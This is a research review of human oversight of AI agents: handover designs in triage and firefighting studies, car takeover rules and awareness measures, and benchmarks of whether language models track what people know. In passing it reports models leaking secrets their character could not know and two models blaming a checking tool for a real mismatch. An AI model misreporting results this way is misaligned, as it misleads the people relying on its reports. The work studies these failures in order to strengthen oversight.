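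| Coactive | Stands by, perhaps doing other work | Alerts the person, brings them up to date and helps them decide | The update takes too long or biases the person |
| Autonomous | States their values beforehand | Decides by itself | Nobody can capture the person's values well enough |

In the supported pattern, a surgeon might interrupt a robot to repair a complication. The robot has a record of the quality of life the patient would accept and calculates that the repair could leave the patient with less, so it reminds the surgeon of this before she decides. The robot doesn't have to determine whether she has forgotten, because repeating one sentence to a surgeon who remembers does little harm. The database agent's log is too long to repeat this way.

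The coactive pattern is closest to the manager's case, since she may be busy with other work when the agent's request arrives. It sets aside time at the handover to brief the person on the task, its progress and the circumstances, but it does not have the agent check what the person already knows or whether they understood the briefing. Van der Waa and colleagues also warn that the decision may be needed before the handover is finished.

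### Triage by health professionals

Some of the same researchers then tried three designs on people. In their 2021 study, van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals to sort patients in a simulated pandemic. Each patient could go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds for everyone, and patients who waited got sicker. The professionals handled 16 patients alone and then worked with an agent under each design:

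- **Advice:** the agent recommended a place for each patient, and the professional decided.
- **Shared work:** the agent divided the patients between them and passed on hard choices, such as two patients with equal scores when only one bed was free. The professional could change who handled each patient.
- **Autonomy:** the agent decided about everyone, following preferences that the professional had stated in a questionnaire. The professional could watch but not overrule it.

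All three agents offered explanations, but the professionals seldom used them during the task. They said they had no time, and one said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, they described the explanations as useful. A designer who only interviewed them might have concluded that the explanations informed their decisions.

The professionals were most likely to ask for an explanation when the agent's choice differed from their own. That is a sensible way to save time, but it would not have helped the database manager, because she agreed with the agent that the table could be removed.

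Many of the professionals changed their decision when the agent's advice differed from their first opinion. The advice was based on choices made by ten non-experts, but they thought it represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". Knowing the source could well have changed how much weight the professionals gave the advice, but the agent had no way to detect their misunderstanding.

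Sharing the work created a different problem, because professionals could no longer use any bed the agent had filled. Most of them therefore felt they had to keep watching the agent's patients as well as their own. If an agent keeps acting while a person decides, the person's knowledge can go out of date, even if they knew everything relevant when they began.

The professionals felt in control when they could see the effects of their decisions quickly. Under the autonomous design, their only influence was the questionnaire they had filled in earlier. They felt little control or responsibility, even though some noticed that the agent was following their stated values. Van der Waa and colleagues link this to the delay between giving an instruction and seeing its effect, and suggest that agents could explain an instruction's likely consequences when a person gives it. But the professionals also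 couldn't overrule the autonomous agent and struggled to keep up with it, either of which could have reduced their sense of control.

On this evidence, the manager might feel less in control of a deletion when a rule she made in the spring prevents it than when she has just approved it without knowing about the warnings.

Seven people are too few for a statistical comparison of the designs. They also all tried the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences. They rated the scenario's realism at about 76 out of 100, although two thought the patients arrived too fast.

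### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, used a similar simulation to try out the three measures of control proposed in the 2021 study. Their 21 participants had no medical background. Each sorted 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each of the three designs, in random order.

In the shared design, the agent gave each patient a score from 0 to 4, based on symptoms, fitness and social factors such as age. A score of at least 3 called for intensive care, and a score between 2 and 3 called for a ward bed. If several patients had scores within half a point of each other, such as 3.2 and 2.9, the agent left the choice between them to the participant. It also let the participant take over when a shortage of beds forced it to offer less care than the score called for. It used no information about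 the participant except their preferences about whom to treat first.

| Measure | How the researchers obtained it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt control | A questionnaire, and participants' later satisfaction with four of the decisions | No significant difference between designs |
| Compliance with guidelines | A nurse with over 20 years of ambulance experience judged which placements complied | 54% overall, and highest when participants shared the work with the agent |
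| Compliance with the participant's own values | A comparison of each placement with the participant's stated preferences | Close to zero in every design |

According to the abstract, participants could exercise more control when they had advice or shared the work. Compliance with the guidelines was higher under both of those designs than when the agent decided everything, which supports this claim. However, participants' ratings of how much in control they felt did not differ significantly between designs. With only about 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in these ratings. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to judge how well people are controlling an agent by how much in control they feel.

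The measure of compliance with guidelines also has a weakness, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that some participants may have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone who would need it more. The measure would count this as a violation, even if the participant had planned further ahead than the guidelines require. The measure of personal values did not work. The researchers suspect that direct questions, such as whether age should matter, did not make people think deeply enough.

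### How the firefighting agent allocated decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested what people knew as part of an experiment with 72 participants, reported in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. Each participant played a simple two-dimensional game, supervising a robot as it searched a burning office building for victims. The game was based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a real firefighting robot.

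Four kinds of decision came up during the game:

- whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate people with mild injuries first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue someone with critical injuries

Each time, the agent announced whether it or the participant would decide, and the participant could change this.

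The agent based its choice on *moral sensitivity*, a predicted score from 0 to 6. To develop the score, the researchers first asked expert firefighters which features of a situation mattered most. They then had 54 people rate how morally sensitive various situations were and say what would have changed their ratings, which produced 1,153 data points. Verhagen and colleagues used these to fit a linear regression for each kind of decision. For sending firefighters in to rescue someone, the result was

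*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*.

*R* is the number of minutes before the building could collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

Suppose the building has 50 minutes left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. The score is then 6.47 − 2.5 = 3.97. The less autonomous agent gave the participant every decision with a score above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous agent's limit was 5.0, so it would decide for itself. With 25 minutes left, the score would be 5.22 and both agents would give the decision to the participant. The researchers set the two limits on either side of 4.2, the score above which the raters were, on average, uncomfortable with a machine making the decision.

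This formula includes nothing about the participant. The formula for whether to extinguish or evacuate first comes a little closer to accounting for what people know, because it adds 1.73 when nobody has found the source of the fire. With one victim and fast-spreading smoke, this raises the score from 2.51 to 4.24, enough for the less autonomous agent to pass the decision to the participant. But the participant doesn't know where the fire started either. The agent hands over the decision because people find it more morally sensitive when the source is unknown, not because the participant is better placed to make it.

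### Trust, agreement and control

Every participant worked with both agents but received only one kind of explanation. The basic message described the situation, the options, who would decide and the predicted moral sensitivity. A second version, *feature contributions*, added a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity. A third, *potential consequences*, instead added the possible good and bad outcomes of each option. The researchers wrote these outcomes by hand before the experiment.

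The table gives the effect sizes that Verhagen and colleagues report. Larger numbers mean larger differences.

| Measure | Effect of the agent's autonomy | Effect of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the agent's ability | 0.11, not significant | 0.19, not significant |
| Trust in the agent's morality | 0.36, higher for the less autonomous agent | 0.19, not significant |
| Stated agreement with its allocations | 0.33, higher for the less autonomous agent | 0.08, not significant |
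| Share of its allocations that participants accepted | 0.63, higher for the less autonomous agent | 0.34, lower with potential consequences |
| Meaningful human control | 0.26, higher for the less autonomous agent | 0.21, not significant |

Verhagen and colleagues compared an agent that left 71 per cent of decisions to participants with one that left them 19 per cent, and concluded that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous agent. Participants changed more of the allocations made by the more autonomous agent, which fits this conclusion. Their stated preferences are weaker evidence, because only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the agents. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

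After working with one agent that kept four-fifths of the decisions and another that kept fewer than a third, almost half the participants did not recognise that the two behaved differently. This is a warning about oversight, because people may not notice how many decisions an agent keeps for itself.

### What happened when the agent described consequences

Participants who read about potential consequences took more decisions back from the agent than the other two groups. With the more autonomous agent, the gap grew as decisions became more sensitive. Above a sensitivity score of about 4.1, the group that read about consequences took back a growing share of decisions, while the other groups' shares stayed roughly flat.

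The overall link between explanations and behaviour was statistically significant but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. That test counted each decision as a separate observation, although each participant made many, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. Comparing the share of allocations each participant accepted avoids this problem and also shows an effect of describing consequences.

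All three groups could see the same facts about the fire, including the temperature and the time until the building might collapse. The messages about consequences may have helped people work out what those facts meant for victims and firefighters, or may have reminded them that they were responsible for what happened. Interviews with 22 participants don't show which explanation is right. Five people who had read about consequences mentioned human control and responsibility as a reason for taking decisions back, but so did four who had seen feature contributions.

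In the database example, the agent might tell the manager that the company will permanently lose several weeks of orders if the backup is incomplete. This could prompt her to check the backup even if the agent left out the warnings. But the agent would first have to realise that the backup mattered. The researchers knew how their game worked, so they could list the relevant consequences in advance.

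The experiment does not show that participants who took a decision back from the agent decided better than it would have. Neither the explanations nor the agent's autonomy significantly affected the share of victims rescued. Most participants rescued every victim, so there was little room for improvement.

Participants could intervene, but they took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that the more autonomous agent kept for itself at scores of 4.2 or higher. Verhagen and colleagues thought people should make these decisions. They recommend that agents involve people more and explain potential consequences.

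The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were aged 18 to 34. Firefighters with years of training might know better than these participants when to intervene, and people might behave differently in a real fire.

### What the participants knew

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's influential account of meaningful human control requires at least one person who designs or works with a system to understand its capabilities and effects. The database agent's developer might meet this condition even if the manager who approves the deletion knows nothing about the backup warnings. Verhagen and colleagues set a stricter test by measuring the understanding of the person supervising the agent.

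The researchers paused each game twice and asked eight multiple-choice questions each time, four about the situation and four about the agent. The answers supplied two of the five parts of their score for meaningful human control. The other three were how much control participants felt they had, whether they changed allocations at the right times, and how far they held themselves and the agent morally responsible. They put all five parts on the same scale and took the lowest as the overall score, so a participant could not make up for poor understanding by feeling responsible.

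The average score was 51 per cent with the less autonomous agent and 47 per cent with the more autonomous one. Some of this difference comes from how the score works. Participants lost marks if they failed to take sensitive decisions back from the more autonomous agent, whereas the less autonomous agent had already passed them those decisions.

Knowledge was often the weakest part. Understanding of the agent determined the overall score in 39 per cent of cases, and knowledge of the situation did in another 19 per cent. However, some questions tested memory for details, such as which victim the agent had found in a particular office. Someone could forget such details and still know enough to make the next decision well.

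The agent never used the participants' answers, so it would have allocated decisions the same way however many questions they got right. The experiment shows that the information an agent gives at a handover can change what people do, but it does not show whether an agent could tell who was uninformed.

The answers could have provided a way to test this. At the second pause, the building had 50 minutes left before it might collapse, and one of the wrong answers was 70 minutes. In the earlier rescue example, the moral sensitivity score was 3.97. Someone who believed the building had 70 minutes left would arrive at a score of 2.97, below the less autonomous agent's limit. An agent with access to that answer could have compared the two scores and corrected the participant's mistake before handing over the decision.

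This would be harder outside a game, because no software sets the time until collapse. A fire officer who says 70 minutes may have just spoken to an engineer who inspected the building, so the agent would face the same problem as with the manager's phone call.

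## Measuring a person's awareness before control passes to them

Verhagen and colleagues could find out what their participants knew by stopping the game and asking. Researchers have measured situation awareness this way since the late 1980s, mostly in simulators. Car makers now have a harder task, because some cars drive themselves on motorways and then return control to a driver who may have been watching a film. The car has only seconds to judge whether that driver can take over.

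### Stopping a simulation to ask questions

The best-known method is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which uses *freeze probes*. A researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant what was happening. In a driving simulator, the researcher might ask how many vehicles are in the left lane, whether the lorry ahead is slower than the participant's car, and which vehicle will force the participant to brake first. The simulator records every vehicle's position and speed, so the researcher can mark the answers before the drive continues.

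The answers can reveal false beliefs as well as gaps. A participant who says the left lane is empty when it contains a van is likely to make a particular mistake. A similar question would have exposed the database manager's error, because she would have said that last night's backup was complete.

But SAGAT tests memory, and people do not need to remember what they can check at a glance. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people monitored six dials. One score recorded how often they looked at a dial within half a second of its pointer crossing a threshold. It correlated more strongly with their performance than their answers to freeze probes did. SAGAT also covers only the facts the researcher thought to ask about.

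*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 ways of measuring awareness and found limited evidence that most of them are valid and reliable. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, though there were concerns about how practical it is.

Even a perfect measure of awareness would not show whether someone will decide well. For example, a driver can know where every vehicle is and still brake too late. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined the results of 87 studies and found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

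### Questions during the task and self-ratings

Researchers can also ask questions without stopping the task, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, compares SPAM and other direct measures with signals from the body. In SPAM, the screens stay on, so the participant can look up the answer, and the researcher records how long they take to respond. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond faster. But a slow answer may only mean that the participant was busy, and the question may make them look at something they would otherwise have missed.

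Self-ratings are easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The score is

understanding − (demand − supply).

On seven-point scales, the database manager might rate her understanding at 7, the demand on her attention at 1 and her supply of attention at 6. Her score would be 7 − (1 − 6) = 12, one short of the maximum, because the request seemed clear and simple. But Zhou and colleagues point out that people cannot report information they are not aware of.

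Freeze probes work in a simulator because the simulation is paused while the participant answers. A real car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, and a driver who is answering questions is less attentive to the road. Interruptions can also distort an experiment. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who considered using SAGAT in a study of takeovers but decided against it, because the questions could draw drivers back into the driving task and reduce the inattention they wanted to study.

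### How a car hands over control

In *conditional automation*, also called Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must be ready to take over when it asks. The United Nations' *Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for one such system, automated lane keeping. It applies at speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Suppose a car using this system approaches roadworks where the lane markings are missing. The takeover request then goes as follows:

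1. The car detects the roadworks and issues the request at once. For an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.
2. It shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on its own screens. It continues to drive and may slow down.
3. Within four seconds, it must make the warning stronger and include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
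4. The driver takes hold of the steering wheel. If the car confirms that the driver is attentive, it switches the automation off. The driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to do this, but it may begin immediately after a severe failure.

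A driver can be physically ready to take over before understanding the situation. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers who had been doing something else got their hands and feet ready quickly but took over significantly worse. The manager's prompt approval is similar, since she was ready to answer before she knew about the backup.

### What the car must detect about the driver

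The regulation requires the car to check three things:

| The car checks for | Evidence that the regulation accepts |
| --- | --- |
| Presence | The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened |
| Availability | At least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control that only the driver can reach |
| Attentiveness during a takeover | One sign, which may be looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors or moving the head mainly towards the driving task |

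If the car cannot confirm that the driver is available, it must give a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver watching a film could count as available by blinking and moving now and then.

None of these checks measures what the driver knows about the traffic. Someone who looks up from a film and faces the road ahead can pass the attentiveness test without noticing that a motorcycle is overtaking. The manufacturer must support its criteria with evidence, but it does not have to show that drivers who meet them know where other vehicles are. Later amendments up to 2025 seem not to have changed these checks, judging by the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

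The accepted signs are also imperfect measures of attention. According to a European Commission study, head movement gives only a rough estimate of where someone is looking and can be misleading. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else. Its criticism concerned rules for less automated cars, whose drivers must watch the road throughout, but the objection applies to Level 3 as well. A technical specification for those less automated cars, summarised by iTeh Standards, divides driver readiness into availability, engagement in driving and intention to intervene, with no separate part for knowledge of the traffic.

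The regulation can omit a test of knowledge partly because the car has a fallback, which is to stop if the driver is asleep. The fallback does not help when a driver responds promptly and then steers into the motorcycle. The database agent can similarly leave the table alone if the manager never answers, but she approves the deletion, so the agent would not use this fallback.

### Predicting awareness from eye movements

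Zhou and colleagues tried to predict what people knew about the traffic from how they had looked at it. The data came from an experiment with 32 participants, 29 of them men, aged 22 to 29. Each watched 33 videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds. The paper's abstract swaps the numbers of participants and videos. The videos showed a three-lane road from the driver's seat, with five or six other vehicles.

After each video, participants rebuilt the scene from memory. They placed the other vehicles and said whether each was faster than their own car, slower or the same speed. Zhou and colleagues combined the errors in number, distance and speed into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a perfect reconstruction. They then trained a model of many decision trees on most of the 1,056 trials and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every trial had been used for testing once.

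The model's predictions from nine measures of eye movements and pupil size had a root-mean-square error of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.72 with the true scores. A version with 14 inputs, including the video's length and how long the participant took to decide what to do, had an error of 0.108 and a correlation of 0.80. A car could not rely on all the extra inputs, because some become available only after the driver has decided.

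The eye-tracking result may be weaker than it looks. The model's average prediction was about 0.71, so if most scores were close to that, a model with an error of 0.12 would not separate informed drivers from uninformed ones very well. An ordinary linear regression on eye-tracking data had almost the same error, 0.126, but a correlation of only 0.36. Two sets of predictions for the same scores would not usually have such similar errors and such different correlations. Zhou and colleagues used different software for the two methods, which may partly explain this. The model had also probably learned from other trials by the people whose scores it predicted, so it might do worse with a new driver.

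The most useful measure was how often participants looked at the rear-view mirror. Those who looked at it more often tended to score better. Participants who looked more at the road tended to score worse, probably because they spent less time looking at the mirror. Under Regulation No. 157, however, a driver who looks mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive.

The score could also miss a serious gap in a participant's awareness. Zhou and colleagues calculated distance and speed errors only for vehicles the participant had placed correctly. Someone who remembered five vehicles perfectly but forgot the one that was braking would therefore lose marks only for the number of vehicles. In about half the videos, a vehicle braked hard and participants had to choose how to avoid it. Their scores were only weakly to moderately related to whether they chose correctly.

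Participants watched the videos on a computer monitor and did not drive. They also watched from the first second, whereas a driver who has just put down a phone has to work out what is happening while control is passing to them.

### Other evidence on takeovers

Looking at the road by itself is a weak predictor of whether a driver is ready to take over. Zhou and colleagues report that Braunagel and colleagues used it to predict readiness with about 60 per cent accuracy, which is not much better than chance if drivers were equally likely to be ready or not.

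*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the situation can matter more than the driver's state. Drivers in a simulator faced two kinds of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash. They faced each with no other task, during a conversation and during a memory task. The researchers recorded the drivers' car handling, sweating, heart rate variability and activity in the front of the brain.

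The type of hazard had the largest effect on the takeover. Manoeuvres around pedestrians took longer and varied more. The conversation and the memory task had smaller effects on how people drove, and the measures of drivers' internal state varied less consistently. A longer manoeuvre may be the right response to someone who is still walking, so it does not mean that drivers made worse decisions. But a system that monitors only the driver would miss much of what affects a takeover.

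Azimi and colleagues also cite earlier research that found drivers are less likely to notice hidden hazards in time, and that they drive faster, brake harder and crash more often than with visible ones. The missing backup is a hidden hazard for the manager.

A rough estimate of awareness can still be useful if a mistake does little harm. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) uses drivers' gaze to measure their awareness and adapt the car's takeover requests. If a car wrongly concludes that a driver has not checked the mirror, the driver receives one unnecessary prompt. According to Azimi and colleagues, earlier work found that alerts adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers.

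### Testing drivers by what they do

The United Nations has drafted a broader set of rules for automated driving, Regulation No. 185. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, according to a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers would have to keep monitoring how their systems perform on the road. This monitoring might eventually provide better evidence on real takeovers.

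The draft requires a driver to be "suitably engaged" before the car gives up control, and governments are still arguing over what that should mean. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several changes, including one that would let the car consider looks at several relevant areas instead of one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An earlier proposal, from April, had listed the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments as possible areas. Considering several areas fits Zhou and colleagues' finding about the rear-view mirror better than the test in Regulation No. 157 does.

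The October proposals would also require the driver to show an appropriate response to the handover. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could take full control again if they were not driving safely. The gradual handover would give the car more direct evidence of how well the person was driving than a guess based on their gaze.

This works because bad driving often becomes apparent within seconds. The database agent could similarly move the table to a recoverable area for a month after the manager approves. But a month without complaints would prove little, because the accounts department might not look for the orders until January.

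### Why an office decision is harder to judge

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study had not seen the scene before the video began, so the eye tracker recorded the whole period in which they could learn about it. A camera that recorded the manager while she read the agent's request would miss nearly all of the period in which she could learn about the old orders. She may have learned about them from a meeting last year, an email this morning or the administrator's phone call.

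The facts a driver needs are few and mostly visible through the windows and mirrors. The system's designer knows in advance what they are: where the other vehicles are, how fast they are going and why the car issued the request. The facts relevant to a deletion might be in a backup log, a contract that says how long the company must keep its records, or a colleague's memory. The manager's next decision might be about a supplier's invoice and depend on different facts.

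Gaze would not reveal much about the facts on her screen either. If she read "a backup exists" three times, she would seem very attentive but still have the same false belief.

A company would also struggle to train a model like the one for drivers. Zhou and colleagues had more than a thousand trials of the same kind, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. The company would need many approvals in which someone had tested what the approver knew, and the results might not carry over from approving deletions to approving invoices. Similar difficulties arise in military command and control, where Salmon's older review of methods, *Situation awareness measurement*, found that nobody had yet developed a valid and reliable way to measure operators' awareness.

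Freeze probes may suit office work better than eye tracking. A table that no program has read for four months can wait while the manager answers a question. The agent might ask her, "When did the last complete backup of this table finish?" In an experiment, this question could spoil the result by drawing attention to the backup, but here that would be useful because she might check it.

The agent could ask this only if it had realised that the backup mattered. If she answered that the administrator had rerun it that afternoon, the agent could look for that copy before deleting anything.

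## Whether language models can tell what a person knows

In many companies, an agent built on a language model could search the manager's emails, meeting notes and earlier requests for clues about what she has heard, though it usually can't watch her eyes.

To use those clues, the agent would have to keep what it knows separate from what the manager believes. The agent has read the log, so it knows that the last few backup runs ended with warnings. The manager believes that last night's backup is complete, based on what she has seen, what other people have told her and what she has inferred, for example that the agent would have mentioned any problem. The agent has to predict her answer from what she believes, then use what it knows to judge whether that answer is good. If it confuses the two, it might reason that no sensible manager would approve the deletion with the backup in doubt, and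 conclude that asking her is safe.

### False-belief tests

Psychologists study this ability with *false-belief tasks*, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In one story, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who expects Maxi to look in the blue cupboard distinguishes what he believes from what is true. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of such tests for language models, also includes simpler *knowledge tests*, in which the model must judge whether someone who could not see or hear something knows about it. The manager's case involves both a gap in knowledge and a false belief.

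*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman then showed that small changes to a task could easily make an older model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 passed the original version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it answered as if the person could not see the popcorn.

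### Stating what a person knows and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can say what a person knows also use it to predict and judge what the person does. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

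| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The first two models and o1-preview date from 2024. The researchers added DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, in a later version of the paper.

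GPT-4o scored 15 per cent on the last question, far below chance. It usually called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, even though it had nearly always answered that the buyer was unaware of the problem. An agent with this weakness could correctly state that the manager has not read the log and still predict that she will refuse the deletion because of what the log contains.

Asking a model to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance, although he or she had no way of knowing about the snake. Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67 to 97 per cent on what people would do and from 25 to 84 per cent on whether they had acted reasonably. GPT-4o still reached only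 42 per cent on reasonableness.

### Results for newer models

In psychology, the *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty people have setting aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less. A 1,350-trial experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapted a test of this for OpenAI models. The models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers after someone had moved it. GPT-5 was almost always right and showed no curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct container a probability of only 12–35 per cent, because it answered where the object could be instead of where the character thought it was.

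Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, set a harder test, in which the model speaks for a character in a game. The model's instructions describe the whole scene, including speech that the character cannot hear or understand. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who speaks no Spanish, what they said. Each scene has a second version with a different secret. Zhang counted how often replies contained the secret from their own scene, then subtracted how often they contained the secret from the other version, to allow for lucky guesses.

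After this correction, the replies of 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, revealed what had been said 67 per cent of the time when the character could not understand it and 72 per cent of the time when the character could not hear it. Yet ten of the 11 models correctly said, in at least 87 per cent of scenes, that the character could not understand the language.

Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 revealed the secret in at most 1 per cent of replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 10 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revealed it in 26 per cent of replies in one condition, but in only 3 per cent when it reasoned for longer. Changing the layout of the instructions, along with the question and the description of the character, raised the rate from 0 to 21 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 per cent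 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The leak stopped when Zhang gave models only what the character could observe. A company could similarly give a second model only the messages the manager has received and ask it whether to approve the deletion. If it approves without the warnings but refuses when they are included, the agent should probably send her the warnings. But the second model would have no information about the administrator's phone call, and its answer might not reflect what the manager thinks the orders are worth.

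### What the manager thinks the agent knows

The manager may have approved partly because she assumed that the agent had checked the backup. To notice this, the agent would have to work out what she believes about its own knowledge, which is a *second-order* belief. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, tested questions like this with up to five layers of belief. Each model answered 200 questions per layer directly, and 100 with instructions to reason step by step:

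| Model | First order, direct | First order, step by step | Second order, direct | Second order, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 94% | 62% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 93% | 33% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 98% | 35% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 76% | 49% | 68% |

The two conditions used partly different texts, so small differences between their results mean little. These questions are also hard for people. In a small pilot, people got a third right across all five layers, but unlike the models, they could not reread the stories.

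When two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, got second-order questions wrong, they usually gave the innermost person's own belief. Asked what the manager thinks the agent knows about the backup, a model making this mistake would answer with what the agent actually knows. It would then miss that the manager was relying on a check that never took place.

You and colleagues also had models write down each event, who observed it, and who knew that those people had observed it. An ordinary program then looked up the answer. Averaged over the four models in the table, this raised accuracy on all five layers from 55 to 77 per cent. Most of the gain came from deeply nested questions, and accuracy at second order rose only from 62 to 67 per cent. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program answered every one correctly, so the remaining errors on those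 questions came from the models' records. In an office, the agent would also miss events that nobody wrote down.

### Conversations in which each side knows something different

The model can read about everything that happens in these stories, but in a conversation it has to find out what the person knows and check that they understand each other. Linguists call the knowledge and assumptions that two people share their *common ground*, and the process of establishing it *grounding*. For example, people ask follow-up questions or confirm what they have heard.

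Grounding can fail without either side noticing when both carry on as if they agreed but understand different things, according to *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026). For example, the agent tells the manager that a backup exists, and she assumes it is complete. Bansal and colleagues argue that agents and users must be able to check that they have understood each other, as well as convey information.

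Language models have tended not to check what a person knows. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which models were 77.5 per cent less likely than people to use grounding, the steps speakers take to establish shared understanding, often because the models assumed it already existed. Those models are now old, but recent work finds related failures when models talk to one another.

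*PARLEY* (2026) gave pairs of models puzzles in which each model had different information. In one puzzle, they had to make two grids match. When a checking tool reported one remaining difference, both models declared the grids identical and blamed the tool. In another, one model submitted "pink flip-flop" as a missing item, learned that this was wrong and submitted it again, while its partner described the remaining differences only vaguely. *PARLEY* attributes 17.4 per cent of failures to poor grounding, as in the second puzzle. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) also finds that teams of models coordinate much less well when information is unevenly shared, though letting them explore helped consistently.

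These experiments paired models with other models. A manager might be better than a model at spotting a vague message, but she has less time to ask about it.

### Estimating a user's expertise

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) tests whether a model can tell how much a user knows about a subject. It gives the model a list of clues to look for in the user's messages. Technical terms, statements of fact and corrections of the chatbot suggest knowledge, while a question suggests that the user lacks the answer. The manager's one-word approval contains none of these clues, so an agent that relied on questions to reveal gaps in her knowledge would miss her false belief.

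Even a longer single message may not contain enough evidence of what a person knows. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had sent them and asked it to place each user on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". They ran every query five times. Agreement between runs was 41 on one set of questions and 31 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28 per cent of the time on the first set and 83 per cent on the second. "Unknown" may be the right answer when anyone could have copied the question from a website. The questions had no real users whose expertise the researchers could check, so the experiment measured only consistency.

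Cao and Huang then built a system that asks the user questions before estimating their expertise. It asked 1.2 rounds of questions on average and was nearly three times as accurate as existing methods. But it learned what to ask from simulated users, whose expertise the researchers controlled by hiding parts of the relevant knowledge. Real people may be less predictable. Cao and Huang cite user studies in which agents often overestimated or underestimated what people knew.

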